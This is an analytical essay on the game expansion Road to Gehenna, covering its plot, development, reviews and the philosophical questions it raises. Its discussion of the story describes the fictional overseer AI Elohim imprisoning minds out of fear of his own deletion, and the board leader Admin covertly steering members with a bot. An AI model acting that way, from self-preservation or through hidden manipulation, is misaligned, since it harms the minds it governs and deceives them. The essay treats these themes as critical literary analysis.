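# Road to Gehenna (2015): the imprisoned minds of The Talos Principle's expansion

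## The game, its setting and its writers

*The Talos Principle: Road to Gehenna* is a story expansion to *The Talos Principle*, a first-person puzzle game about artificial minds living in a computer simulation after humanity has died out. The Croatian studio Croteam, until then best known for the *Serious Sam* shooters, developed both games, and Tom Jubert and Jonas Kyratzes wrote both. The expansion came out for Windows, Mac and Linux on 23 July 2015, seven months after the base game. A remaster of both, *The Talos Principle: Reawakened*, came out in April 2025 and added a new chapter about the simulation's origins.

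Gehenna is a New Testament word that many scholars read as hell. The series takes its name from an argument its writers invented for a fictional Greek philosopher: if a machine such as the bronze giant Talos can be conscious, then humans may be conscious machines too. The expansion assumes that its player has finished the base game and remembers its ending.

### The base game

The player wakes as an unnamed android among ruins and greenery. A disembodied voice introduces itself as Elohim, a Hebrew word for God, and tells the android to earn eternal life by solving the puzzles scattered through Elohim's gardens. The only thing Elohim forbids is climbing the tower in the middle.

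The player pieces together the truth about the place from voice recordings and computer terminals in the ruins. Global warming thawed the permafrost and released a virus that killed everyone. As people died, researchers stored what human knowledge they could in databanks. One of them, Alexandra Drennan, began a program called the Process, which would keep running after humanity was gone and, over a very long series of attempts, would produce a mind fit to carry on humanity's legacy. The gardens are its testing ground, and the android is one of its attempts.

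Puzzles can measure intelligence, but Drennan also wanted free will, and a mind that solves every puzzle because a god told it to hasn't shown any. The tower is forbidden so that a mind can show free will by disobeying. Milton, a text program on the terminals, urges each mind to question everything, above all Elohim. William Kirk, who reviewed the expansion for GameCloud, remembered Milton finding contradictions and hypocrisy in everything Kirk typed.

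A mind that obeys to the end and accepts Elohim's offer fails the test, and the Process starts again with a new version. A mind that completes an extra set of puzzles can become one of Elohim's messengers, who help later minds. Only a mind that disobeys and reaches the top of the tower passes. It wakes in a robot body on an empty Earth, and the simulation, which now has no purpose, deletes itself.

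Elohim knows that this wipe will destroy him too. Drennan's design needed an authority for minds to defy, but after running for so long Elohim had come to fear his own end, and he meant it when he forbade them to climb the tower. Electron Dance's one-sentence summary of the plot ends with "the simulation itself is frightened to die". He gives way when the android reaches the top. *Road to Gehenna* is about something he did before that, while he was still afraid.

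### The rescue

During the Process, Elohim removed certain minds and locked them up one by one in a part of the simulation that the others never saw. With the wipe already under way, he calls this a mistake and sends a copy of his messenger Uriel to free the prisoners before the wipe reaches them. The player is that copy, which the game labels "URIEL_COPY". Players knew the original Uriel only from hints on the walls near the base game's hardest puzzles.

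Players can free seventeen of the prisoners by solving the puzzles around them. The cell of the eighteenth, Admin, is much harder to reach. Admin was the first to arrive in Gehenna and runs the message board on which the prisoners have built a society. The freed minds are meant to leave by ascension, a transfer out of the simulation before it disappears, but some are reluctant to trust an envoy from their jailer.

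Elohim's reasons for picking these minds are less clear than reviewers made them sound. Kirk wrote that they were the ones with the potential to climb the tower, and that Elohim trapped them to keep the simulation running. Hayden Dingman, in a PC World review that CIO reposted, called them failed minds who have no idea what they did wrong. Kill Screen's *Road to Gehenna is the harrowing of an online hell* attributes their imprisonment to disobedience. Electron Dance is more careful, saying that nobody knows but that perhaps each had made some progress towards independence, though not the kind the Process was looking for. Kirk's version is a guess, but it fits best with the frightened Elohim of the base game, since a mind that could reach the top of the tower could end him.

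Reviewers also disagreed about when the story takes place. John Walker, in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Wot I Think*, placed it parallel to the events of the base game. Chris Thursten at PC Gamer placed it afterwards, and Dingman was more exact, starting it when the base game's hero has ascended and everything left behind begins to vanish. Savage's *The Talos Principle is getting an expansion* quoted Jubert's line for the press release that the new narrative "both branches off from and expands the original character's journey", which would suit either reading.

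The plot supports Thursten and Dingman. In the base game, a successful climb shuts the simulation down, and in Gehenna the wipe has begun before Uriel frees anyone, so a mind has already passed. But Walker is right about the years before the rescue. Elohim banished the prisoners while the Process was still running, and their society developed at the same time as the events of the base game.

### A cycle of play

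The expansion opens in a temple that serves as a hub, from which the player can enter four worlds in any order. The worlds reuse the base game's scenery, and Croteam added no new tools. Jammers switch off force fields and gun turrets, and connectors relay coloured beams of light to the locks that need them. The player can also climb on boxes and use fans to throw things through the air. The reward for solving a puzzle is a robot in a cell. In the base game it was a sigil, a piece shaped like a block from *Tetris*, and collecting enough sigils opened the next door.

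The puzzles are harder from the start, mostly because they are bigger, but the better ones rely on rules that were there all along. "Bunny Hop" is a tiny enclosure that looked impossible to the critic at Electron Dance. Uriel gets through by blocking a power beam with his own body. In "Air Delivery" the player has to realise that a jammer keeps working while a fan blows it about.

Once the cell is open, the prisoner goes to the central island to wait with the others for ascension. The player goes to a terminal, where the message board has new threads and fresh replies to old ones. The posts include arguments about Uriel, gossip, short stories, and text adventures that the prisoners wrote for one another and that the player can play. The player answers by choosing from scripted replies, and Thursten noticed that Uriel tends to slip into the language of the King James Bible whatever the choice.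 Uriel joins the board at a low rank, which limits what he can read, and he rises in rank as he takes part. The player then moves on to the next puzzle.

Players get almost all of the story this way, as text. Elohim speaks to the player throughout the base game, but in Gehenna he is silent while Uriel works and speaks again over the ending. Milton's long cross-examinations are gone too. Electron Dance's critic got to know the prisoners far better than the base game's scattered wall messages had allowed, and wanted to catch up with the board after every puzzle. Croteam advertised the expansion as four hours long, but Thursten took five to clear the standard puzzles and Kirk spent fifteen on his review.

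The player can finish the game by freeing seventeen prisoners, but reaching Admin also requires collecting stars. Croteam hid sixteen of them around the four worlds, and getting to them often takes an unusual use of a puzzle's equipment or a jump that looks too long to make. Any ten stars open another world, which has the game's most difficult puzzles and seven puzzle pieces. According to Gamepressure's *Endings*, fitting the pieces together unlocks Admin's prison, which is down a flight of stairs behind the main computer in the hub.

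This matters when judging the story, because it has two quite different last acts. A player who skips the stars sees one ending, in which Admin stays behind. A player who gets down the stairs can choose from three more, and has to settle with Admin who takes the one place left. Players can also easily miss the second act by accident. TrophiesHunter's *The Talos Principle* warns that starting the ascension from the hub terminal clears the player's progress and leaves no earlier save to reload.

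### Two writers and four months

Jubert joined the series first and brought in Kyratzes, who sometimes wrongly gets sole credit for *Road to Gehenna*. A level designer at Croteam had enjoyed *The Swapper*, a 2013 puzzle game written by Jubert about moving one's consciousness between cloned bodies, and the studio asked him for something similar with more robots. Jubert thought of Kyratzes because he had once written a two-part essay on *The Infinite Ocean*, Kyratzes's short game about machine sentience. Jubert told Electron Dance that his own first pitches for *The Talos Principle* were "less biblical in every way", and he wanted a partner whose writing had a mythological quality. Kyratzes led the work on the overall structure and the religious themes. The base game's credits list Kyratzes as the writer of the spoken dialogue and static texts, and Jubert as the writer of the interactive conversations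 and the messages on the walls.

Croteam had not planned a story for the expansion. Jubert recounted in a blog post, *Project Announcements* (May 2015), that the studio had been building extra-hard puzzles for some time before deciding it needed a story after all and coming to him in January 2015. Churning out more Milton and Elohim did not appeal, and he and Kyratzes began pitching different ways to use the same world.

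The writers discarded at least three premises. One was set in the distant past, when the simulation was still in development and researchers commented on the player's every action. Another was set on a second server with the same rules but a different archive of human texts, which had produced a very different Elohim and Milton. In the third, beings from the far future discovered the system and started to explore it. The 2025 remaster's added chapter, *In the Beginning*, returns to the simulation's early days, roughly when the first discarded premise would have been set.

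The idea they kept, a society of prisoners, had its seed in the base game. Kyratzes told the website Cane and Rinse, in *A look inside The Talos Principle with Jonas Kyratzes*, that the very limited exchanges between characters in the wall messages had been fun to write, and that a whole cast who could talk to one another was a natural next step. He did not want to make a cheap "more of the same" add-on. (Dingman's verdict was "More of the same", which he meant as praise.)

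By the middle of May the story was in the game, and the script had grown to about the length of the original's. Jubert called that overambitious. He also said that the two of them had designed Gehenna as an experiment, a safe place to try new ways of interacting with a game before a sequel he already considered inevitable.

The writers abandoned their old division of labour during those four months. Kyratzes told Electron Dance that the credits still show it only because the team forgot to update them, and that the writing was "much more interwoven". By Jubert's rough account, Kyratzes generally wrote the more literary material, including many of the text adventures and short stories and a wonderfully bad adventure serial that runs on the board. Jubert wrote the direct conversations and the interactive pieces that play tricks on the player, such as an art gallery and a version of the prisoner's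 dilemma. The scenes in which characters argue directly with Uriel are therefore mostly Jubert's, and a reading of the game that relies only on Kyratzes's interviews will miss much of the purpose of its dialogue.

### Do the puzzles belong to the story?

Kirk and Thursten both regretted that *Road to Gehenna* had so few new tools and so little new scenery. Kill Screen's critic had a more serious complaint, that the expansion's puzzles and story have little to do with each other. The critic thought the base game had at least hinted at links between its puzzles and its themes. The expansion's puzzles only continue an earlier pattern, and their pairing with the story relies on the base game to work. The critic forgave this in an expansion, and also pointed out that a player can ignore the prisoners' drama and just solve puzzles.

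Kyratzes has an answer to this sort of criticism. He told Cane and Rinse that the story is not separate from the play but "underneath the gameplay, waiting to be dug up", and that he and Jubert left the connections for players to find because philosophy works by exploration. But he was answering a question about the base game, where the claim is easy to defend because the puzzles are the test. Someone who works through them obediently for twenty hours has been a subject of the Process all that time, even if they never read a terminal. In Gehenna the test is over and somebody else has passed it. The puzzles now serve only as elaborate locks, and they would work just as well if two prisoners traded cells.

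The order of work probably explains much of this. On both games, many of the puzzles already existed when the writers joined. Jubert had been in the same position on *The Swapper*. Reviewers praised how well that game's story and play fitted together, but in June 2015, five weeks before *Road to Gehenna* came out, he posted that he thought the team had failed to achieve this. The puzzles tested the player's brain, he thought, but otherwise had no real connection to the story.

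Kirk took the opposite view from Kill Screen's. He felt that the base game's quick puzzles and long texts never quite fit together, and he kept abandoning the reading for the next puzzle. Gehenna fixed that for him without changing any mechanics. The player has been talking to the robot in the cell, so opening the cell matters, and Kirk saw a "definitive link" between the puzzles and the texts for the first time.

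Both critics can be right, since Kill Screen was looking at how the puzzles work and Kirk was looking at what happens when one is solved. The link Kirk describes is weaker, but the plot depends on it. Electron Dance's critic at first assumed that each release was a good deed, then slowly realised that solving each puzzle was also taking Gehenna apart.

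## Should the prisoners be freed?

Each prisoner in *Road to Gehenna* sits alone in a cell and doesn't know why. They all live in a world that someone else can erase.

Being confined to a cell is a smaller hardship than it looks. Electron Dance's critic pointed out, in a comment under the second part of the site's essay, that minds in the base game can communicate only by terminal or by paint, and that the player can't talk even to the two robots on the tower. The prisoners can't walk about, but they can converse regularly, which hardly anyone could do in Elohim's gardens.

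The prisoners' ignorance began when they arrived. Dingman's review on CIO opens with a passage, apparently from the game, in which a traveller asks a messenger the name of the city ahead and finds that the messenger has gone for good. Like the prisoners, everyone else in the simulation depends on it, including Elohim, who can't leave either.

Opening a cell ends only the prisoner's confinement. Elohim admits to a mistake but doesn't explain why he made it, and a freed prisoner who stays in the simulation will still disappear when it does.

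### Why Elohim locked them up

The game establishes little here beyond the fact that Elohim banished these minds and now regrets it. Chris Suellentrop, writing for Kotaku Australia after playing one of the four worlds, called them "followers", though some reviews call them disobedient. Players have added their own explanations. Titanium Dragon (2016), in *Road To Gehenna*, wrote that Elohim banished everyone who didn't follow his orders. Zatharel, in *Game Review*, gave reasons that would cover almost anyone: some had defied Elohim, some had listened to him too much and others weren't good enough.

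The prisoner D0G's case shows how little evidence there is. According to Electron Dance, the base game terminated him because his "positional values moved outside the parameters of the known world", meaning that he had left the map. That could be disobedience, if he went looking for a way out, or failure, if he fell through a hole in the scenery. Electron Dance's critic counts it as a possible step towards independence. But the line gives only D0G's position, not his motive, and it describes him as terminated, though he turns up alive in Gehenna.

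There may be no hidden answer. Jubert told Electron Dance that late in the base game's development he gave most of the characters in the wall messages a "tombstone", so that their stories had some closure. D0G's line was probably one of these. Croteam didn't ask Jubert for an expansion story until the month after the base game came out, so the line was almost certainly written before anyone had thought of a prison.

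Electron Dance's critic similarly guesses that Admin may have been tinkering too much with the terminals in the gardens, since he went on to create Gehenna. This too is an inference from what a prisoner did in Gehenna to what he did before.

Elohim's motive is better established than anyone's offence. The critic at Electron Dance finished the base game thinking that Elohim feared his own end but had done nothing wrong. After playing *Road to Gehenna*, the critic thought it was clear that Elohim had been undermining the Process. Kyratzes replied that he had always wanted some ambiguity. He said that minds are supposed to challenge Elohim, but Elohim "takes that too far, out of desperation, out of fear". In his view, Elohim may have endangered the whole Process, or may have accidentally done a better job than intended.

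In that state, Elohim didn't need to accuse every prisoner of the same thing. Kirk's theory that all of them could have climbed the tower is probably too strong. To imprison them, Elohim only had to be unsure that they wouldn't, and a mind that had wandered outside the map would have worried him whatever it was doing there.

It is stranger that Elohim wants to save these minds in particular, since the simulation's archives hold countless others that nobody is coming to rescue. Electron Dance takes the rescue as an admission that the prisoners had all shown some independence. Guilt seems a simpler explanation, because Elohim chose to lock these minds up himself, while the others were discarded by Drennan's design.

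### Gehenna and the Harrowing of Hell

The original Gehenna was a valley near Jerusalem where, according to the Old Testament, people sacrificed children by fire. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Take The Road To Gehenna With Talos Principle Expansion* explained this history when Croteam announced the game. The article also included a claim, made from memory, that the valley later became a burning waste dump, but there is little ancient evidence for this popular story. By the time of the New Testament, the name had come to mean hell.

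The name Gehenna suits almost any theory of why the minds were imprisoned. It can suggest a hell for the disobedient or a dump for failures. It also recalls child sacrifice, and Elohim, who calls the minds his children, could be said to have sacrificed them to save himself. The closest match to the plot is Matthew 10:28, which Dingman quotes in CIO. The verse warns of one who can destroy both soul and body in Gehenna, and the prisoners also face destruction rather than the endless torment of the popular idea of hell.

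Kill Screen's critic compares the rescue to the Harrowing of Hell, the Christian tradition that Christ, between his crucifixion and resurrection, went down among the dead and led out the righteous who had died before him. Painters often show him standing on the broken gates of hell and pulling Adam up by the wrist. Unlike Adam, the prisoners in the game ask who sent their rescuer, Uriel, and the answer is the person who built their prison.

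The same critic calls the game a story about the rapture, the belief that God will lift the faithful out of the world before its final troubles. That fits the timing better, because Uriel has to act before everything ends. The rapture also leaves people behind, as the game does with the minds in the archives.

The writers were used to treating scripture this freely. In *The designer is god--or the devil--in The Talos Principle* (Couture, 2015), Kyratzes said the Garden of Eden fascinated him partly for its contradictions and for the way people had re-imagined it over centuries. He was talking about the base game, in which God finally submits to one of his creatures. In the expansion, God admits that he locked up the wrong people.

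### The case for rescue

Uriel's orders rest on an argument that seems too obvious to need stating:

1. The wipe is about to erase the simulation.
2. Ascension preserves anyone who leaves by it.
3. Survival is worth the loss of Gehenna.
4. So Uriel should free the prisoners.

The player knows the wipe is real, having seen the simulation delete itself at the end of the base game, but the prisoners have to take Uriel's word for it. Kirk wrote in GameCloud that the hub conveyed impending doom very well but that the puzzle worlds, where the cells are, looked much as they had in the base game. Walker at Rock Paper Shotgun thought these worlds looked more broken than the originals, but prisoners who have lived among ruins for a long time would struggle to notice further decay.

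Ascension is harder still to check because nobody in Gehenna has gone through it. Even a player who has seen the ending can doubt that ascension preserves anyone.

The prisoners also have reason to distrust Elohim's messenger, Uriel, even though the game's Steam page describes his journey as "a mission of mercy and redemption". They heard Elohim promise eternal life in the gardens, and the minds that believed him failed the test. His promise of survival ought to make anyone nervous. The messengers are also minds that chose to serve Elohim when they could have defied him. Electron Dance notes that all the prisoners have been through Milton's training in doubting everything. If its critic is right that Elohim locked them up for signs of independence, they are the minds least likely to trust Uriel.

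Elohim has no obvious reason to trick the prisoners, because the wipe will destroy him whether or not anyone escapes. It isn't sinister that he sent a servant, either. He has no body to carry a jammer with, and Electron Dance's critic supposes that Elohim's programming lets him make puzzles but forbids him to solve them. But this defence works only for someone who already believes in the wipe, since a prisoner who doubts it will also doubt that Elohim has stopped trying to save himself.

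The third premise, that survival is worth the loss of Gehenna, depends almost entirely on the first, even though it seems to pose a hard choice between a life and a home. If the wipe is coming, the prisoners will lose Gehenna whatever they do, and by leaving they give up only the short time they had left there. Otherwise, Uriel is breaking up a society for nothing.

A prisoner could treat the decision as a bet. Suppose she would value life after ascension as much as life in Gehenna, and she thinks the wipe is as likely as not. She should then leave only if she thinks ascension is more likely than not to work. The surer she is of the wipe, the lower the chance of success she should accept, and if she is certain of it, she should leave if ascension has any chance of working.

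Her two doubts are connected, though. She heard about both the wipe and ascension from Uriel, and if Elohim is lying about one, he is probably lying about the other. So for most prisoners, the decision depends on whether they believe Uriel. As Dingman points out in CIO, Uriel can offer them no solid evidence.

A prisoner might believe everything she is told about the wipe and still rather end with Gehenna than outlive it. Zatharel describes some of the prisoners as unwilling to leave behind what they have created. Better evidence about the wipe wouldn't change such a prisoner's mind, because she already knows what will happen.

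### Can a prisoner refuse?

A prisoner can't refuse to have the cell opened. When the player solves the puzzle, the robot comes out, regardless of what it has posted on the message board. Refusing ascension is a separate matter, and players' accounts of it differ.

Zatharel says that the player has to persuade everyone to save them all, but also that everyone ascends except the one who makes a sacrifice. Titanium Dragon found that the player had a meaningful choice only with Admin, and that even this choice barely changed the ending. Electron Dance's critic worried that some prisoners might refuse to be freed if the player performed poorly on the board, but doesn't report that any did. The seventeen will probably leave even if they object. Admin's fate does vary, but that depends on the player's choices and on there being only one place left.

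If one of them did stay, the wipe would delete that mind along with everything else. Electron Dance's critic feared that the prisoners might be "unwittingly embracing oblivion", and it matters whether they know what staying means. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill wrote that if someone is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, it is fine to grab him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the danger was only possible, Mill thought it enough to warn him and let him decide.

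By that standard, Uriel should start by talking, since he has time to warn the prisoners and a message board to do it on. If the wipe were minutes away and a prisoner still thought it was a lie, he could reasonably force her to leave, because she would be choosing death by mistake. But this wouldn't justify forcing someone who understood the danger and still preferred to stay.

The player can do little to accommodate prisoners who don't want to be freed. The story doesn't end until all seventeen are out, so the only sure way to respect a refusal is to leave that prisoner's puzzle unsolved and never finish the game. This matches Steam's description of the mission, in which Uriel wants to free the damned "at all costs".

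### Three readings of captivity

Dingman, writing in CIO, reads the game as Plato's allegory of the cave. In the *Republic*, Plato imagines prisoners, chained since childhood facing a wall, who take the shadows on it for the whole of reality. One of them gets out, sees the sun and comes back, and the others think he has ruined his eyes. Uriel has the same problem, since he must persuade people to leave the only world they know.

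The prisoners' picture of the outside does resemble the shadows in Plato's cave. They have scraps of human history to work from, and PC Gamer's reviewer enjoyed how persistently they misunderstand the small details. But unlike Plato's prisoners, they know that they are in prison. And Uriel has spent his whole existence inside the simulation, so he has never seen the sun. Dingman also says that the board gives only an illusion of community, but the prisoners argue with one another and read one another's stories, which makes their community real, however little they know about the world outside.

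Kill Screen's critic argues that the prisoners must leave their community for the real world. The critic describes the community as a little heaven in hell, with small moments of beauty, but finds it shallow and two-dimensional, and quotes St Paul on seeing "through a glass, darkly" now and face to face later. Conditions in the cells support this view, since the prisoners know one another only as text and have no identity beyond their usernames, while Uriel can walk through enormous landscapes.

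That last comparison is weak because Uriel's landscapes are part of the same simulation as the cells and will be erased with them. They show that a cell is worse than a garden, but not that a virtual life is worse than a real one. The prisoners could have the gardens without leaving the simulation if someone opened the cells and kept the servers running.

Electron Dance's critic asks whether anyone needs to be "freed" from a virtual world. For some people, the critic writes, the real world is the prison and "freedom is found in the virtual". Forums have no direct equivalent in ordinary life, since they are less formal than a board meeting and easier to join in with than a crowd of friends at the pub. The critic also connects the idea of virtual freedom with Kyratzes's dislike of technophobia.

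The best support in the game for this reading is how the prisoners spend their time. In the gardens, every mind was a candidate in someone else's experiment. When Elohim removed the prisoners from it, he unintentionally gave them their first chance to live for something other than the test, and they used it to make art. GameCloud's review found that much of their creative work returns to the theme that freedom is in the mind of the beholder.

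The prisoners' state of mind won't keep the servers running. They had learned to live with the cells and with not knowing why they were there, but they could do nothing about their dependence on the simulation, which is the only part of their captivity that will kill them. Of the three critics, Electron Dance's made the best case for life in Gehenna, but still spent the game afraid that some of the prisoners would refuse to leave.

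## The message board and its rulers

The life in Gehenna that Electron Dance's critic admired takes place entirely in writing. Each prisoner has a terminal in their cell and can talk to the others only by typing.

### Posts, votes and bans

A member starts a thread and others reply. Some threads have a picture, a story or a game attached. Members can vote a post down, and moderators can silence whoever wrote it.

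Critics compared the message board to different parts of the internet. PC Gamer's review likened it to an early-1990s bulletin board, "complete with community politics and moderator drama". GameCloud and Kill Screen compared it to Reddit, the discussion site where readers vote posts up and down. It looks like a bulletin board but works more like Reddit. GamesRadar+ called it a microcosm of the internet or even of society. It is an odd society, because its members don't need food and can't hit or rob one another. They can only speak and be heard, so whoever moderates the board governs almost everything in their lives.

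Kill Screen's critic noticed the Reddit term "shadowbanned" on the board. A shadowban hides a member's posts from everybody else without telling him, so he goes on posting but nobody answers. A shadowbanned Reddit user can still see his friends, but in Gehenna a shadowban would amount to solitary confinement without the prisoner's knowledge.

According to Zatharel, four members run the board: Admin, who built it, and three moderators. Orc, whom Zatharel calls Borg, probably by mistake, is belligerent. Spider is rebellious, and the other moderators eventually lose patience with him. The third is a learned researcher into the human past whose name reviewers spell differently: MrMulcifer in Kill Screen, MrMulticuber in Zatharel and MrMulciber in Titanium Dragon. Titanium Dragon is almost certainly right, since Mulciber is the architect who builds the fallen angels' palace in *Paradise Lost*,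 and the series had already named a program after the poem's author, Milton.

Among the ordinary members, FrankEnstein wishes people would spell his name correctly. It's a standard forum joke, but the others have never seen his face or heard his voice, and know him only by that name. MAC writes an adventure serial that never ends.

Players disagree about how well this cast comes across. Titanium Dragon thought seventeen prisoners were too many for such sporadic conversations, and found only MrMulciber at all interesting. GameCloud's reviewer said that players would recognise each robot by name, and enjoyed seeing his own behaviour change the robots' opinions of him. Both describe the same scripted posts, and they may disagree because one chose to read more of the board than the other. Once freed from their cells, the robots all behave alike, whatever they were like on the board. A player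 on Backloggd, a site for user reviews, complained that a freed robot looks at you blankly and runs away.

### Art made of typing

Most of what the prisoners make can be typed on a keyboard. Rock Paper Shotgun's review mentions short-story competitions and exhibitions of ASCII art, pictures made from letters and punctuation marks. The prisoners also write text adventures, games that describe a scene in words and let the player decide what to do next. Electron Dance's critic compared the whole board to a big, dense work in Twine, a tool for making branching stories out of linked passages. The critic had usually found Twine games hard work, but spent most of *Road to Gehenna* seeking out more of the board.

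The prisoners' main subject is humanity, though none of them has ever met a human. They work from a small stock of records and have nobody to correct them. Chris Suellentrop, playing the first world for Kotaku Australia, came across a text about electric sheep, a nod to Philip K. Dick's novel about androids. There are also musings on cats. Walker, writing for Rock Paper Shotgun, read all this as satire of online communities in which people who know very little hold "cast-iron opinion". The satire is fair to forums but a little hard on the prisoners, who can't look things up as forum users usually can.

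MAC's serial, *The Adventures of Jefferson Goldboom in the 9th Dimension*, now in its 125th instalment, is the best example. In the passage Walker quotes, Jefferson adjusts his guitar, as he always does when he is thinking, and realises what has gone wrong. He once invented "the ninth chord" and played it to defeat the Wizard of Crime, and the vibrations must have expanded the dimensional continuum. The other members sincerely praise each instalment.

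Much of this looks like human culture with some details wrong. The title and the guitar recall *The Adventures of Buckaroo Banzai Across the 8th Dimension*, a 1984 film about a physicist who is also a rock musician, with Jeff Goldblum in a supporting role. Ninth chords already exist and are named after an interval, but MAC seems to have thought that there were eight chords and that a hero could invent another.

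Walker loved the serial for its "genuinely cruel mockery" of communities that congratulate themselves on mediocre work, though he admitted he probably shouldn't have. The cruelty depends on imagining MAC as a human hobbyist with access to better books. But MAC is a prisoner who has written 125 episodes about a man who can go anywhere, and his readers are prisoners too. Their taste is terrible, but their encouragement keeps him writing, and he would have very little to do without it.

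Some of the interactive pieces are tests. Jubert's prisoner's dilemma borrows a problem that game theorists have studied since 1950. In the usual version, the police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer both the same terms:

| | The other keeps quiet | The other informs |
|---|---|---|
| **You keep quiet** | You serve 1 year | You serve 3 years |
| **You inform** | You go free | You serve 2 years |

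Whatever the other suspect does, you save a year by informing. He can reason the same way, so you both inform and serve two years each, when you could have served one.

The prisoner's dilemma is a natural puzzle to give to people in cells, but Gehenna's prisoners are better placed than the suspects in it because they can talk and will have to deal with one another again. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments in which computer programs played the dilemma against each other many times. The winner, called tit for tat, cooperated on the first move and then copied its opponent's previous move. Cooperation could benefit the players without anyone supervising them, but the people who ran Gehenna were not willing to rely on that.

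### Lamb and Spider

According to Electron Dance's critic, the game's big secret is that Gehenna's leaders have been using a bot called Lamb to keep the community under control. They discuss this work in locked threads that ordinary members can't read, and they believe it is their job to stop the community from falling apart. They threw out Spider, one of their own, when he proved too rebellious for them.

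After Uriel has freed the other seventeen, Admin confesses to Uriel that he manipulated some members to preserve order, because they differed so much in how far they had accepted their surroundings.

The board made this easy because its members know one another only through text and have little chance of noticing that a program is steering them. The ranks also helped, since they limit what Uriel can read at first. A newcomer assumes that some threads are closed to him for now, so a few more closed threads don't look suspicious.

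After playing one world, Suellentrop guessed that the game might be a comedy about Reddit, perhaps influenced by *The Circle*, Dave Eggers's novel about a technology company that wants to measure and share everything. He said he would need to finish the game to know whether he was right. The votes and ranks fit his guess, but the later plot makes them look fairly harmless. A downvote at least comes from another member, whereas Lamb lets the leaders get the result they want whatever the members think.

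### Admin's defence

Electron Dance's essay opens with a line from the game: "There was nothing here when I first arrived. Did you know that?" It sounds like Admin, who was the first prisoner, and it is the strongest thing he could say for himself. His case goes roughly like this:

1. Without the board, every prisoner would be alone in a cell.
2. The members disagree so deeply about their imprisonment that, left to themselves, they could wreck the board.
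3. Steering them in secret prevents this, and harms them less than isolation would.
4. So Admin was right to steer them in secret.

The first premise is true, and players who have just discovered Lamb will want to give it less weight than it deserves. Admin made the only good thing in these people's lives, and he had reason to think it was fragile because he remembered Gehenna before it existed.

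The second premise is harder to judge because the leaders never let anyone test it. Electron Dance's critic found cynicism and cruelty on the board along with the humour and relentless positivity, and Kill Screen's critic found trolls, but the community had survived them all. Admin could reply that it survived because of Lamb, which may be true, but he could have said the same however sturdy the community was.

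Spider's isolation is the biggest problem for the third premise. If isolation is so terrible that preventing it justifies deceiving members, then it was also terrible for Spider, and the leaders did it to him on purpose. Admin would have to say that they isolated one member to protect the others from isolation. That could be a defence, but it needs evidence that Spider was about to destroy the board, and Electron Dance reports nothing against him except that he was rebellious.

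The steering also probably didn't have to be secret. Moderators can remove posts and ban people under rules that everyone has read. In *Perpetual Peace*, Immanuel Kant argued that a policy affecting other people's rights is wrong if it could work only if kept secret. Lamb fails this test, at least if its usefulness depended on the members not knowing its purpose. Admin seems to expect that they would object, because he may ask Uriel to erase the traces of his manipulation before the ascension.

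Electron Dance's critic wanted to tell Admin, "You're just like Elohim, except at least he's contrite", but the game didn't offer that reply. The comparison is a good one because both rulers feared that a mind under them would end their world. Elohim removed the minds that worried him without telling them why, while Admin deceived some of his members and helped to remove Spider. If Elohim imprisoned these minds for their independence, Admin punished Spider for the same quality.

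Elohim and Admin aren't equally guilty. Elohim put people in cells, while Admin was a prisoner himself and gave the others something to live for. Elohim was protecting himself. Admin could say that he was protecting his neighbours, though he was also protecting his own position and what he had made. But Elohim has admitted what he did and is trying to undo it, whereas Admin doesn't confess to Uriel until the members are out of their cells and there is no order left to preserve.

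One critic didn't manage to make Admin see his mistake but reports that a player can, so what Uriel says to him matters even though Gehenna is finished. Titanium Dragon found the conversation thin next to the base game's long arguments with Milton, and cared too little about Admin to feel the weight of the decision that follows.

### One place left

Gamepressure's guide counts four endings, and a long review on Backloggd describes the same four. The seventeen ascend in all of them.

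| What the player does | Uriel | Admin |
|---|---|---|
| Starts the ascension without freeing Admin | Stays | Stays, still in his cell |
| Frees Admin and persuades him to give up the place | Ascends | Stays |
| Frees Admin and gives him the place | Stays | Ascends |
| Frees Admin and remains with him | Stays | Stays |

Anyone who stays is still there when the simulation disappears. Another Backloggd reviewer had no interest in collecting the stars that open the way to Admin and resented needing them for the best ending.

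Admin and Uriel can't both go because the transfer has room for only one more mind. The long Backloggd review points out a problem with this. If Admin is still locked up, Uriel has to stay because there isn't enough bandwidth for him, but if Admin is free, there is enough for one of them, even though opening a cell shouldn't create bandwidth.

In the game, somebody must remain behind because of a shortage of room, but the story would make more sense if somebody had to stay to carry out the transfer. Uriel would have to do it while he was the only one available, and either he or Admin could do it once Admin was free. This would fit Zatharel's summary, in which one person must make a sacrifice so that the others can be free. It is a repair to the plot, though, and the writers may not have intended it.

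The first and last endings save exactly the same minds. A player who frees Admin and then stays with him does the extra work without getting anyone else out and leaves the last place empty, though Admin does end up outside his cell and in company. If only the number of survivors matters, either of the other two endings is better.

Choosing between Admin and Uriel is harder. Admin built the society that the seventeen are leaving, and Uriel has only just arrived, but Uriel has deceived nobody and has spent the whole game rescuing people. Uriel also benefits if he persuades Admin to stay, so a player ought to examine his argument carefully.

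The same Backloggd reviewer called the sacrifice a cliché with no thematic purpose and thought Croteam had added the extra endings as a small reward for collecting stars. The reward explanation is plausible, but the choice does have a purpose in the story, because it puts Admin in Elohim's position. Elohim did this harm because he couldn't face his own end. If Admin gives up the last place, he accepts his own end for the sake of someone he could have tried to out-argue.

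If Uriel erases the record as Admin asked and Admin ascends, he goes with the members he manipulated, who no longer have the evidence. If Admin stays behind, the deletion protects only his reputation. Uriel could agree out of kindness, since the members have just lost their home and might prefer to remember it as something they made freely. But Admin always had a kind reason for deciding what they should know. If Uriel leaves the record alone, the members can make up their own minds about Admin, and some might forgive him.

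## Are the prisoners persons, and do they survive?

Giving up the last place in the ascension is a sacrifice only if minds like Admin and Uriel have lives to lose and ascension would have saved them. The series takes its name from an argument about whether a machine can have such a life. The writers gave players much less information about whether ascension would save them.

### The Talos principle

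The argument appears in the base game as a short text on a terminal, which The Talos Principle Wiki reproduces in full. Its fictional author, Straton of Stageira, writes in 260 BC about Talos, a bronze giant with a single vein of liquid running through him. Talos moved as he chose, spoke and had desires, and he died when the liquid drained out, as a man dies when he loses his blood. Straton reasons roughly like this:

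1. Talos was a machine, and only his construction and materials made him act.
2. Talos had all the essential properties of a man.
3. So a machine can have all the essential properties of a man.
4. So a man may be a machine too.

Straton offers no proof of the second premise. He lists what Talos did and wanted, and assumes that Talos was conscious. But a bronze figure could walk around and talk about its desires without feeling any. Talos is also a myth, so nobody can check whether he was conscious.

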